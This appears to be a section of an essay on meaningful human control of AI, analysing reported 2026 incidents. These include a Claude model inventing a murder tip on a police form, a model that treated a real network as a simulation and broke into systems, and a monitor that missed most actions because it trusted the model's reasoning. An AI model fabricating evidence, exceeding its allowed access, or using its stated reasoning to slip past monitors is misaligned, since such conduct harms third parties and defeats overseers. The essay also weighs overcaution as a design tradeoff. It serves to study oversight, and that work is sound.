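An incident in Anthropic's October report shows what these conditions require. On 18 July 2026, the company was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene,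 although the page contained no description.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A temporary worker with the same instructions would have known without being told not to invent evidence about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports the police's reminder that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. The model did what the test asked and didn't respond to this reason, so it failed the tracking condition. A longer list of forbidden actions would have helped with this form, but no list can cover every page on the internet.

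It is less clear whether the tracing condition is met. Anthropic kept records, identified the tip as its model's work and informed the police, so there is no doubt which company is responsible. But the condition requires a person who understood what the system might do. Somebody decided to send a model to random live pages and let it submit forms. If it didn't occur to them that some of those forms might go to the police, there may have been no such person.

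The records also went unused for a long time. The police first heard about the tip on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. The delay did little harm because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. If a detective had spent those weeks looking for the imaginary suspect, tracing the tip in October would have been far too late.

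This test wasn't under meaningful human control, even though staff could have switched it off at any moment. This conclusion is useful because it directs attention to what the model was responding to and who had thought about the consequences. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since shut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. That makes another false tip from such a test much less likely, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising why it shouldn't send one.

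The word "relevant" leaves a gap in the standard. A surveillance system might respond perfectly to the reasons of the police chief who bought it, and the chief might gladly accept responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the reasons of the people under surveillance are relevant too. But when the two sides disagree, tracking and tracing don't determine whose reasons should prevail. Elkus's second problem, that the wrong people are in control, would remain.

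### What overseers see

People who supervise an AI system rarely watch it directly. They read logs, summaries and warnings, the kind of relation Ihde calls hermeneutic. These reports leave things out, and supervisors can misread them.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for further break-ins. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Nobody could have read them all, so the company relied on one of its models to find out what its other models had done.

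Anthropic also tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the break-ins. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only what had happened, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they relied on what the model had written about its beliefs.

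Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, however. The same monitor caught the internal research model largely because the model's reasoning acknowledged the harm it was causing. Because a model's explanation can either conceal a problem or reveal it, overseers probably need to examine the actions by themselves first, and then compare them with the explanation.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite good evidence against it, limits how much it helps to add a person to check the monitor. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from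 82 to about 45 per cent.

Expertise gave the radiologists some protection, but even the best of them erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They were also doing a familiar job and could judge the image for themselves. Someone supervising an AI agent through a 30-hour task has had much less practice, and may have little evidence besides the agent's own account.

People can also trust a machine too little. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer. A reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms in a week may understandably ignore the next warning. Companies could test whether reviewers trust warnings too much or too little by occasionally planting known faults and false alarms among their cases.

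### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, puts faithfulness to human intent first.

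The rule about failing targets the behaviour that Anthropic calls persistence. A model that followed it would have given up on the data it was supposed to pay for. The rule would help less in cases that no rule covers, such as the police form. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke no explicit rule against submitting forms, so a model could rank obedience above everything else and still send the tip. To meet the tracking condition, a model would also have to recognise reasons that nobody had written down.

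That is a problem for any code that puts human control first. A model that uses its own judgement to fill gaps in the rules may also use it to decide that a rule doesn't apply, as Mythos 5 did when it treated a real network as a simulation. Designers could reduce the risk by letting the model's judgement add restrictions but never remove them. The model could refuse to submit a form even if the rules allowed it to, but it couldn't enter a system that the rules put off limits, whatever it believed about that system. Users would have to accept that such a model would sometimes stop for no good reason.

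It is uncertain whether a company will accept that tradeoff. Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it published it, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic had a more cautious version of Mythos 5 but chose the one its staff preferred to work with. Microsoft will face the same choice the first time a model that follows the code finishes fewer tasks than a competitor's.
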